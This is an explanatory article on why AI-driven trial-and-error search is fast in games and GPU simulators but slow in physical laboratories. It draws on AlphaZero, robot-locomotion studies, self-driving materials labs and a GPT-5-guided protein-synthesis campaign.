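# Why AI trial and error is slower with physical experiments than in simulation

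## What a trial is, and what sets the speed of a search

An AI system can search for something new, such as a winning strategy, a stronger alloy or a drug, by trial and error. It proposes a candidate, a test gives the candidate a score, and the system uses the score to make its next proposal. The system may get through thousands of candidates a second when the test runs on a computer, but a well-equipped laboratory may manage only a few hundred a day when the test needs a furnace, a robot arm or living cells. This difference in speed helps explain why AI has advanced much faster in some fields than in others.

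In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that became the strongest player of the board game Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, suggested that similar techniques might work on other structured problems, including "searching for revolutionary new materials". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, wondered whether a room-temperature superconductor, which would carry current without resistance and without cooling, might be "out and about there" (quoted in Nextgov: *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI*, 2017).

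Quartz's *DeepMind wants to find the next miracle material* describes two conditions that Hassabis set. The program needs a realistic simulator of its environment, so that it can test faster than is physically possible, and an objective function, which is a single number to maximize or minimize. Go meets both conditions, because a short program can hold the rules and the number is the chance of winning. For a superconductor, the critical temperature, below which resistance vanishes, is also an obvious choice of number.

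Materials science lacked a simulator. Evan Reed, who led a computational materials group at Stanford, told Quartz that no physics-based code could predict the critical temperature of a high-temperature superconductor. A typical sample holds around 10^23 atoms, and a program would have to calculate their behaviour repeatedly for different arrangements, which Reed called "completely intractable". Gerbrand Ceder of Berkeley thought the nearest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's games would be a machine that makes many compositions, measures them and repeats the process.

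DeepMind later decided to build something similar. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, announced an automated laboratory, due in 2026, to make and measure hundreds of materials a day, and again gave superconductors as an example. Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, reported that an AI agent from Alibaba's Damo Academy had found four new superconductors. But in the abstract of a September 2026 talk at Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, Artem Mishchenko, who leads DeepMind's new laboratory, still described the step from digital discovery to physical reality as "the primary bottleneck".

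### The search loop

The Go program and the automated laboratory both repeatedly propose something to try, test it, score the result and learn from it. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network combined with a search algorithm plays games against itself, and the outcome of each game is the score. Training then adjusts the network to better predict moves and winners, and the improved network plays the next games.

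A self-driving lab, in which software chooses the experiments and machines run them, goes through corresponding steps. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists them as prediction, selection, physical execution, measurement and learning, after which selection begins again. King traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery.

A trial is a single test of one candidate, which produces a score. A simulated trial runs on a computer and might be one game of Go, one walk by a virtual robot or one calculation of a molecule's energy. A physical trial happens in the real world, so a person or machine has to carry it out, for example by mixing a powder, heating it and measuring the result.

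Besides running trials faster, a computer can return a game to its starting position and replay it, in as many copies as the hardware allows. Laboratory experiments can't be reset this way. In *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study screens in which biologists alter genes and watch how cells respond. They point out that a series of these experiments follows a single path, and each round gives only one real example of where a choice led. To address this, they hide some of the results they already have, let the software choose as if it had never seen them, and then reveal them. This gives the software more practice but no new facts about cells.

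The score can also differ in reliability. When a program searches for a mathematical proof, a proof checker such as Lean determines whether each attempt is valid. *NOVA* (2026) treats this as the ideal case and contrasts it with the search for molecules, where a laboratory test or a simulation may pass a bad candidate or reject a good one. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) similarly contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

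Research done entirely on a computer can move very quickly. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, gives the example of a public table of the largest known networks of 126 specified kinds. Contributors replaced records in it 192 times between January and 7 October 2026. The table's history is patchy, and DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the burst, but contributors did not have to run a physical experiment for each attempt.

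### Time and cost

Two formulas describe most of the gap. Suppose a search needs N trials. The equipment runs B of them side by side (the batch size), and t is the cycle time, from choosing a trial to having its result. If each batch starts when the last one ends, the whole search takes

T = (N / B) × t

The fraction N / B, rounded up, is the number of rounds, where a round means choosing a batch, running it and learning from the results. Throughput, the number of trials completed per unit of time, is B / t. The cost is

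C = F + cN

where F is the fixed cost of the equipment or software and c is the marginal cost, the price of one more trial once the equipment exists. Dividing by N gives an average cost per trial of F / N + c. The fixed part shrinks as trials accumulate. The marginal part stays, and in a laboratory it includes materials that each trial uses up.

In an invented example, a laboratory wants to test a million candidates using plastic plates with 384 small wells, a common format. At one plate a day, the search takes about 2,604 days, or a little over seven years. A simulator that completes 1,000 trials a second needs about 17 minutes, which makes it 225,000 times faster. If each well uses $5 worth of materials, the laboratory spends $5 million in addition to the cost of its robots. If each simulated trial costs a thousandth of a cent in computing, the million trials cost $10.

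At the same two rates, a search takes much longer as the number of candidates grows. For example, according to Zhang and colleagues, there are nearly 20,000 human genes to alter one at a time, roughly 200 million pairs and about a trillion triples.

| Candidates | Laboratory, 384 a day | Simulator, 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (single genes) | 52 days | 20 seconds |
| 1 million | 7 years | 17 minutes |
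| 200 million (pairs of genes) | 1,400 years | 2.3 days |
| 1 trillion (triples of genes) | 7 million years | 32 years |

The last row shows that the simulator's speed doesn't explain everything. Brute-force search, which tries very many candidates with little or no selection and keeps the best, becomes impractical even on a computer when there are too many candidates. Go has about 10^170 possible positions. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis explains that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, learned which moves were plausible and examined only the most promising lines of play. Fast trials made that learning possible, and the learning reduced the number of positions the program had to consider.

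The formula for T also makes real equipment look slightly faster than it is, because it treats B and t as independent. A robot that handles samples one after another takes longer over a bigger batch. Slow reactions can also keep equipment below its top speed. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, describe a reactor of their own that could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed but took about 100 an hour on the longer reactions they studied.

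Trials on computers can also wait in queues. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten AI agents tested ways of training neural networks, and the time for each trial included running, evaluation, waiting and logging. Together the agents completed 18.15 trials an hour, about eight times the rate of one agent. The shortfall from ten times to eight is small compared with a factor of 225,000.

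### Why the number of rounds matters

The number of trials and the number of rounds are separate constraints, because the software learns between rounds. Suppose a laboratory can afford 960 trials. It could run them all at once or in ten rounds of 96. Materials cost the same either way, and if each round takes a day, the single batch finishes nine days earlier. But the software would have to choose all 960 candidates before getting any results, whereas with ten rounds it could use the results of the first 864 trials to choose the last 96.

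*Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* (2020) describes two extremes for searching a library of molecules. One is to test a single molecule per round, so that the most up-to-date model guides every choice, but retraining the model each time takes a very large amount of computation. The other is to choose all the molecules in one round, which avoids the retraining but can give worse results.

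Mathematicians have studied how many rounds are enough using "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a player must learn from noisy results which of several options pays best. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that, for N trials, a number of rounds on the order of log log N is enough to match the best worst-case performance of a player who learns after every trial. For a million trials, that is about 3 rounds, give or take a constant factor. This is encouraging for laboratories, although a bandit player can try each option many times, while a chemist will never try most of the candidates even once. Good design also cannot eliminate rounds altogether. For the task of identifying the best option, *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of rounds, which rises with the number of samples needed.

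Some practical evidence suggests that modest batches do little harm. In *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a study of choosing data for models of how materials respond to loads, batches of three or four gave about the same accuracy as the same total number of tests run one at a time. According to the paper, larger batches can delay the correction of a model's errors, so this result may not hold for a batch of 384.

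Choosing a batch size is harder for people who run automated laboratories, because it also affects when the next round can begin. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (2026) lists whether a platform should start 8, 16 or 24 experiments as an open problem. With a smaller batch of more informative samples, researchers can start the next round sooner and with a better idea of what to try.

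Spending more money increases batch size much more easily than it shortens cycle time. A laboratory that buys ten more machines can run ten more trials at once, but a cell culture that needs six weeks to respond will still need six weeks. If a search needs 30 rounds of learning and each takes six weeks, it will last about three and a half years, however large the batches are. A simulator that takes one minute per round would finish the same 30 rounds in half an hour.

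### Four quantities and a condition

The speed and price of a search therefore depend on cycle time, batch size, the cost per usable result and the number of trials needed. Physical measurements are noisy, so a laboratory often has to run replicates, which are repeats of the same trial, and average them to get a usable result. In the invented example, running each candidate three times would lengthen the search from seven years to 21.

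Volk and Abolhasani added increasing amounts of random noise to a simulated optimisation problem and found that the search performed worse as the noise grew. They conclude that in many cases high throughput cannot compensate for imprecise experiments. The number of trials needed depends partly on the problem and partly on how well the software chooses them. Bayesian optimisation, for instance, chooses each trial using a statistical model of the results so far and the uncertainty in that model's predictions.

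This arithmetic favours simulation only if the simulation has high fidelity, meaning that it agrees closely with the result that matters. Without fidelity, a fast simulator can produce a million wrong answers in 17 minutes. Fidelity is not a problem in Go, because a game on a simulated board is a real game of Go, but a simulated material is an approximation. In an abstract for the Acceleration Consortium, Mishchenko writes that most AI models for materials learn from computed datasets that "often diverge from experimental truth".

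Simulation can still replace some physical experiments. DeBardeleben argues that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach an experiment, although validating it requires real-world measurements. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis hopes for a virtual cell realistic enough that biologists could explore it by computer and use the laboratory only to check what they find. He suggests that this exploration could perhaps be orders of magnitude faster than at the bench.

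Hassabis has also loosened his condition since 2017. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he asked for lots of data "and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from a public archive of about 170,000 structures. AlphaFold can predict a new structure within seconds, but determining even one in the archive by experiment could take years, and biologists took decades to build the archive.

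## Why games and simulators can run millions of trials at once

In late 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with a single algorithm. AlphaZero is now an old system, but it shows how fast trial and error can run in ideal conditions, and DeepMind published how many games it played and how long that took.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Its neural network took a position as input and produced a probability p for each possible move and a number v that predicted the result of the game.

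Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 800 short simulations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. It then picks a move, usually one that the simulations visited often. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to score it: z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Other chips take batches of positions from these games and adjust the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

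l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network's own move probabilities differ from π, the move probabilities from the 800 simulations. Reducing this second term trains the network to suggest immediately the moves it could previously find only by looking ahead. The last term, with a small constant c, keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ from growing too large.

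DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play. Each network trained for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks.

| Game | Games played | Training time | Games per second | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
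| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 1,360 | 0.04 seconds |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 560 | 0.08 seconds |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 170 | 0.2 seconds |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. A year later, the paper *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) presented the final version, which needed about nine hours of training for chess and 12 for shogi, but 13 days for Go.

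Most of this speed came from the number of chips. Together, the 5,000 chips played 1,360 games a second, so each chip averaged one game every 3.7 seconds. At that rate, a single chip would have needed more than five years to play the same 44 million games. In the formula for search time, the batch size was in the thousands and the cycle time was a few seconds.

AlphaZero also lost little time between rounds. In AlphaGo Zero, each new version of the network had to beat the best earlier version by a set margin before it could generate games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest network. In chess, it updated the network about 22 times a second, so new games used what it had learned from finished ones almost immediately.

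### Why games are easy to repeat

AlphaZero computed each new position from the rules of the game alone, and nothing outside those rules can change a game's result. In a chemistry experiment, an impure ingredient or a humid day can affect the outcome.

A computer can also reset a game almost instantly. AlphaZero depended on this even within a single game, because each of the 800 simulations before a move started from the same position. At 0.04 seconds a move, the 5,000 chips ran about 100 million simulations every second. To do the same, a chemist would need 800 identical copies of a half-finished reaction before deciding what to add next.

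The exact score is available as soon as the game ends, so a program never has to repeat a game to confirm who won. DeepMind did have to add one rule, that very long games of chess and shogi count as draws.

Finally, games can run on separate chips at the same time and share only the current network, so twice as many chips can run about twice as many games. Laboratories can add equipment too, but a company can rent thousands more chips within minutes and return them the next day.

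### Thousands of robots on one chip

A simulated robot is data, so a computer can copy, reset and score it much as it does a game. The simulation only approximates the gravity, friction and collisions that affect a real robot.

Modern simulators run many copies of a robot on one graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. The simulator stores the joint angles, speeds and positions of all the copies in arrays. In one pass, the GPU calculates the forces on every robot and advances the simulation by a fraction of a second. A neural network then takes these arrays as input and outputs an action for each robot. Further passes calculate the scores and return fallen robots to the start.

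Running the physics and the neural network on the same chip saves a lot of time. In older systems, an ordinary processor (CPU) calculated the physics and a GPU ran the neural network, so data had to move between them throughout training. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing these transfers helped cut training on many tasks at once from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on a single GPU.

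Robotics researchers usually measure throughput in steps per second, added up over all copies of the simulation. A step is one small advance in simulated time, and one trial, such as an attempt to walk across a room, may contain hundreds of steps. A simulator that completes a million steps a second might finish about a thousand 1,000-step trials every second.

In *SmallSatSim*, Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues (2026) measured how much the copies contribute to speed. Their simulator models small spacecraft that manoeuvre close to other objects in orbit. It ran 4,500 steps a second with one spacecraft and 10.9 million with 4,096, about 2,400 times as many. Each spacecraft's simulation slowed from 225 times real time to 134 times, so the gain came from batch size, as with AlphaZero. Together, the 4,096 spacecraft completed more than six days of simulated flight every second.

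A GPU has an advantage only when it runs many copies of the simulation at once. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a comparison of simulators using a humanoid robot, the CPU was fastest for a single copy. The physics can also run entirely on a CPU. In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot hand at 2.6 million steps a second on a workstation CPU, which left the GPU free to train the network. With algorithms that let simulation and learning overlap, their training ran three to ten times faster than comparable systems on the same machine.

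Running more copies of a simulator at once eventually stops making it faster. The aircraft simulator in *FALCON-S* (2026) reached 19.5 million steps a second with 16,384 copies and peaked at 73.6 million with 262,144. With more than a million copies it slowed to 67 million, because the GPU could not move data to and from its memory any faster.

Learning can level off before the simulator's speed does. Joshi and colleagues note that PPO, the most common algorithm for training robots this way, reaches a point where more copies no longer improve its performance. More chips also bring smaller gains than they did for AlphaZero's games. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand to turn a cube in about 35 minutes on one consumer GPU. Eight data-centre GPUs took 11 minutes, only about three times faster, although the team had not adjusted the training settings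 for the larger machine.

### Harder physics means fewer trials

Throughput falls quickly when simulated objects touch, bend or flow. A simulator must detect which surfaces are in contact and calculate forces that stop them from passing through each other, and changing one force can alter the others. In Playground, a simulator built by Zakka and colleagues, even possible contacts take up computing time because the program has to fix the size of its arrays in advance.

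In one set of results, a simulated humanoid learning to walk completed about 120,000 steps a second on flat ground but only 30,000 on rough ground. Camera images also add computation, because the simulator has to draw one for each copy of the robot.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for surgical robots, which have to handle tissue, blood and thread. On a standard test in which a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole, the simulator ran 2.03 million steps a second with 8,192 copies. On a task in which a tool pushes a soft body towards a target, throughput levelled off at around 512 copies and reached only 8,860 steps a second, about 230 times fewer.

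The cart and pole are two rigid objects with two joints, so a few numbers describe them completely. The simulator represents a soft body as many particles, with rules about how far apart neighbouring particles should be and, in some models, how much volume they should fill. At every step it adjusts the particles repeatedly until they roughly satisfy all the rules. A soft body therefore requires much more computation than a cart, so fewer copies fully occupy the GPU. At 512 copies, each soft body advances about 17 steps a second, compared with about 250 for each cart.

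| Simulated task | Steps per second | GPU | Includes learning? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft without contact | 10.9 million | A100 | No | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Cart and pole | 2.03 million | RTX 4090 | No | Ou and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot, flat ground | 417,000 | A100 | Yes | Zakka and colleagues |
| Humanoid, flat ground | 120,000 | A100 | Yes | Zakka and colleagues |
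| Hand turning a cube | 76,000 | A100 | Yes | Zakka and colleagues |
| Humanoid, rough ground | 30,000 | A100 | Yes | Zakka and colleagues |
| Tool pushing a soft body | 8,860 | RTX 4090 | No | Ou and colleagues |

These figures give an idea of scale, but they are not directly comparable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot-hand research, explains that a throughput figure means little without the number of copies, the type of GPU, the length of each time step, the amount of computation used to solve the physics, and whether the count includes drawing images and training the network. Of 47 papers in the review that named a simulator of this kind, 19 did not give the number of copies.

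Gupta and Rohilla (2026), in *Alloy*, increased the number of copies running in one simulator from one to 64 and measured the total throughput. It would have risen 64-fold if every copy had kept running at full speed. It rose 39-fold for a robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet lying on a table and 13-fold for water being poured. AI coding agents then used the simulator to train robots. A four-legged robot learned to walk with 95% success in about four minutes, using 4,096 copies. Learning to pour water took much longer, 38.5 minutes with 512 copies, and reached 92% success.

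Researchers can recover some speed by simplifying the physics. Ou and colleagues chose a fast method that handles rigid, soft and liquid objects in the same way, because more detailed methods often require too much computation for training robots. They acknowledge that their method is less accurate for contact between rigid objects, which could matter when a robot has to grasp something. Calculations of molecules and materials involve the same trade-off between speed and accuracy, and it is often more severe.

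Simulators can get even rigid objects wrong. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a real steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes 16 times, and compared the results with 16 copies in each of several simulators. In the most accurate simulator, the cubes' final positions differed from the real ones by an average of 2.5 centimetres, even after the researchers had paired simulated and real cubes as favourably as possible. They also found that copies with identical starting conditions could end differently. A GPU doing many calculations at once can introduce tiny numerical differences, and a collision can make them larger. So although a simulated robot is easy to reset, it may not repeat its last run exactly, whereas a chess program can.

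### Learning to walk in simulation and on a real robot

Researchers have taught four-legged robots to walk both in simulation and directly on hardware, so walking is a good test of how much simulation helps.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to walk forwards, backwards or sideways and to turn in response to joystick commands. On one consumer GPU, 8,192 simulated copies of the robot gathered 250 million steps of experience in about 11 minutes, including three minutes spent preparing the code. The researchers gave the copies slightly different bodies and different amounts of friction underfoot so that the robot would not rely on one exact set of conditions. They then loaded the trained controller onto a real robot with no further training.

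The robot walked on concrete, grass, pebbles and sand without falling. It also stayed upright in all ten trials on a wet vinyl sheet, which stood in for ice, while a version trained with only one level of friction fell in three. Leaving conditions out of the simulation caused more falls on slopes. A version trained only on flat ground, with no variation, fell in nine of ten trials when it walked across an incline.

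In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a real 12-kilogram robot to walk forwards from scratch. The robot chose 40 actions a second and learned from 20,000 of them, or a little over eight minutes of movement. The whole session took 17 to 30 minutes, depending on the method and the surface. The extra time went mainly on picking the robot up after falls, turning it around at the edge of the training area and dealing with safety stops.

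| | In simulation | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Following joystick commands in any direction | Walking forwards |
| Robots | 8,192 copies | 1 |
| Experience | 250 million steps | 20,000 steps |
| Time on the clock | About 11 minutes | 17 to 30 minutes |
| Real falls during training | None | 15 to 39 |

The times are surprisingly close given that the real robot learned from 12,500 times less experience. Some of that difference comes from the algorithms. Bohlinger and colleagues used one that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, while Naik and colleagues used PPO, which needs fresh experience for each update. Using experience less efficiently makes sense when a simulator can easily generate more. Joshi and colleagues conclude that in large simulations elapsed time matters more than the number of steps, since researchers can get more steps by adding GPUs.

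The real robot also had an easier task. When Bohlinger and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps to walk in any direction, one of their two methods failed and the robot stood still. With the other method, it fell 43 times and learned to move in several directions, but more slowly than commanded. Simulation is fast enough to cover many directions, surfaces and pushes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), a simulated humanoid was trained on rough ground while being pushed, and the whole training took 15 minutes on one GPU.

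Bohlinger and colleagues also relied on simulation for their hardware result. Before using the real robot, they compared several learning algorithms on a simulated one, with ten runs for each setting, and chose the algorithm that learned fastest and fell least. Making the same comparison on a real robot would have required a person to pick it up after every fall.

A real robot that takes 40 steps a second needs 72 days of continuous walking to gather 250 million steps. A faster computer may help it learn more from each step, but cannot make its legs swing or its body fall any faster. More robots would gather experience in parallel, but each one costs money, wears out and needs someone to look after it.

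Scoring is also harder on hardware. A simulator provides its robot's exact speed, whereas the real robot had to estimate its speed from readings of its joints and an accelerometer. Speed was the main part of the score, and the estimate was consistently too low, partly because the robot had no sensors to detect which feet were on the ground.

Humanoids make the problem worse because they fall more easily. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) simulated one humanoid at a time to find out what learning on a real one would require. With the paper's method, the simulated robot learned to walk from about 13 minutes of experience and fell around 440 times while learning. If a person needed one minute to stand a real robot up after each fall, the resets alone would take more than seven hours.

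*Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a Stanford University project, reported that humanoids were still rarely trained to walk directly on real hardware. The team used a robot arm to support a humanoid while it practised, detect when it failed, reset it and score it. In a simulator, a few lines of code do the same jobs for thousands of robots at once.

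## Why a physical experiment takes hours or days

A chemist can't reuse a sample, because each trial turns the ingredients into something else. The next trial needs fresh ingredients, and much of the time is spent waiting for them to react. A fallen robot, by contrast, can try again once a person stands it up, which takes about a minute.

### One sample from start to finish

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a laboratory that makes new solids from powders. Its robots work inside a sealed box of nitrogen, because even traces of moisture can spoil the ingredients. The team was looking for lithium compounds that conduct ions well enough to use in solid batteries. Between 3 November and 26 December 2025, the laboratory made and measured 352 samples. AI agents running on GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, designed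 263 of them.

The samples were made from a set of 21 metal chlorides, which a laboratory can buy in advance. Once these are in stock, one stage takes up most of the remaining time.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Weighing out powders | 19 minutes per sample |
| Mixing | 20 minutes per sample |
| Heating | 21 hours per cycle, up to six samples in each furnace |
| Grinding and preparing for X-rays | 37 minutes per sample |

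A person then seals the sample under plastic film and carries it to an X-ray machine outside the box, which shows what crystals have formed. A press squeezes another part of the powder into a pellet while an instrument measures how well ions move through it. Fei and colleagues believe robots could do all of this, but they kept some manual steps because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

The robots spend a total of 76 minutes handling each sample. If they could do it instantly, a sample would be ready for measurement in 21 hours instead of a little over 22, or about 6% sooner.

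Measurement can add another long wait. In *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information*, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2026) made sodium compounds in A-Lab, a related laboratory for powders that tolerate air. The team used X-rays to check whether the right crystal had formed. But to measure how well a sample conducted ions, they had to press it into a pellet and reheat it to near the temperature at which they had made it. They did this for six samples out of dozens.

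Cleaning takes less time than in a traditional laboratory because robots can use a new vial, crucible or plate for each sample, but someone still has to restock these containers.

### What a faster robot cannot speed up

Solid powders react where their grains touch. The product forms a layer between the grains, and atoms then have to cross that layer for the reaction to continue. They do this by hopping between sites in the crystal. As Scragg (2026), in *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials*, explains, each hop needs enough heat to overcome an energy barrier. The time an atom takes to travel a distance L is roughly

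t ≈ L² / D, where D = D₀ e^(−E/kT)

D is the diffusion coefficient, E is the energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and D₀ is a constant that depends on the material.

Based on the formula, using finer grains or more heat should save time. Finer grains give atoms less far to travel. If D is 10⁻¹⁶ square metres per second, an invented value, atoms need about 11 hours to travel two micrometres but less than three hours to travel one. With a barrier of two electronvolts, raising the temperature from 1,000 to 1,100 kelvin makes diffusion about eight times faster.

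Too much heat can ruin the sample. Many of the chlorides that Fei and colleagues used melt at low temperatures or start to evaporate, so each crucible had a lid. For most samples, the software set the furnace to three-quarters of the ingredients' average melting point.

Too little heat can leave the reaction unfinished. An early sample containing lithium, manganese and scandium still seemed to hold some unreacted scandium chloride after heating at 450 °C. One of the agents noticed and tried 500 °C, then 550 °C. A sample made with a slightly adjusted recipe eventually conducted ions about three times as well as the first. Each new temperature required another heating cycle, so this simple correction took days.

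Laboratories can't always speed up cooling either, because the cooling rate can change the material they make. Scragg explains that fast cooling can preserve an arrangement of atoms that otherwise exists only at high temperature, while slow cooling gives the atoms time to rearrange. In a solar-cell material made of copper, zinc, tin and sulphur, the arrangement of the copper and zinc atoms depends strongly on the cooling rate below roughly 200 to 265 °C.

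How fast cells divide often limits the speed of a biology experiment. The common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, so growing a billion cells from one takes around ten hours. Many human cells take about a day to divide, so the same growth would take about a month.

Ageing tests can take longer still. If a battery needs two hours to charge and discharge, 1,000 cycles take 83 days. Engineers can run the test at a higher temperature to wear the battery out sooner, but they then have to assume it fails for the same reasons as in normal use.

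Researchers can sometimes avoid these limits by redesigning the experiment. Scragg proposes working with thin films, which a special furnace can heat by 20 to 100 °C per second. Biologists can make some proteins without growing a new batch of cells for every test. But such changes only work for suitable problems, and a faster robot arm can't replace them.

### More samples a day, but the same wait

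Automation helps most with handling and with the hours when nobody is at work. A person who works 40 hours a week is present for less than a quarter of the week. If an experiment finishes at 2 a.m. on Saturday, a person may not start the next step until Monday, whereas a robot can start it immediately.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes A-Lab running after midnight with nobody in the room. The work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots can't always recover on their own. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. The article still puts the lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. A robot doesn't make powders react 100 times faster, so this gain must come mainly from handling many samples in parallel around the clock.

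Laboratories also save time by pipelining, or starting new samples before earlier ones are finished. A stage with n machines that each handle b samples in s hours can process nb/s samples an hour. The stage with the lowest rate limits the throughput of the whole laboratory, but the cycle time for each sample is still the sum of the times at every stage.

In the laboratory Fei and colleagues built, two furnaces that hold six samples each can heat about 14 samples a day. The weighing station could handle about 76 a day, and the grinding and X-ray preparation about 39. Four more furnaces could nearly triple throughput before grinding became the limit, but each sample would still take more than 22 hours.

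The laboratory averaged 6.6 samples a day, about half of what its furnaces could have heated. Samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating profile, so some places probably stayed empty. The manual steps before each new round of decisions probably caused delays as well.

Pipelining also has a drawback for learning. To keep the furnaces full, the software has to choose the next samples before it has results from the ones being heated. Pipelining works well when the team wants to explore many different compositions, but it helps little with a sequence like the scandium one, where the agent needed the result at one temperature before it could sensibly choose the next.

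The slowest stage sets the pace for the whole laboratory, so Scragg recommends that making a sample and measuring it take about the same time. A laboratory can use quick measurements on every sample and slow ones on only a few.

### GPT-5 in a robotic protein laboratory

One of the largest published campaigns of this kind combined GPT-5 with robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes the model's six-month search for a cheaper way to make proteins.

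The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open bacteria. A laboratory mixes this extract with DNA that encodes the protein, then adds salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals. The cells' machinery still makes protein after the cells are dead. The team used a protein that glows green, so an instrument could estimate the amount of protein from the brightness of the mixture.

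GPT-5 designed mixtures for 384-well plates. Each plate had room for four copies of 78 mixtures, and the other 72 wells held controls and samples of known concentration. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

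| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without example mixtures or results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, including some that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, data-analysis tools, a paper on the previous record, better DNA and extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in approach |
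| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Human experts' criteria for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

The first results were noisy. For some mixtures, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was above 40% across the four copies. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The median variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

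By the end, producing a gram of protein cost $422, about 40% less than the previous record of $698. The largest improvement came in round 4. GPT-5's contribution to that improvement is hard to determine because the model gained new tools and a copy of the record-holders' paper at the same time as Ginkgo improved the DNA and the extract.

The $422 figure came from people testing the most promising mixtures by hand in two-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the liquid than in the robots' plates. The winning mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate. Of the six mixtures the paper lists, the one with the highest average yield in plates cost $466 per gram in tubes. Plate tests were therefore enough to identify promising candidates, but not to determine which was cheapest. The $698 figure came from another group's published results, so the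 two were not tested side by side.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the campaign covered only one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, six were visible on a standard gel.

People did a lot of work throughout. They prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the instructions that turned GPT-5's designs into robot movements. They also grew the bacteria for the extract, starting with an overnight culture and moving it to a larger vessel the next day. The protein for the reference samples came from another culture that grew for 24 hours. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, staff had to find and buy them. They could not find a supplier for most of the enzymes it suggested.

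Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had basic design flaws. On one of them, a unit conversion mistake meant that the wells being tested received glucose and ribose but none of the other ingredients GPT-5 was supposed to choose, and they made no protein.

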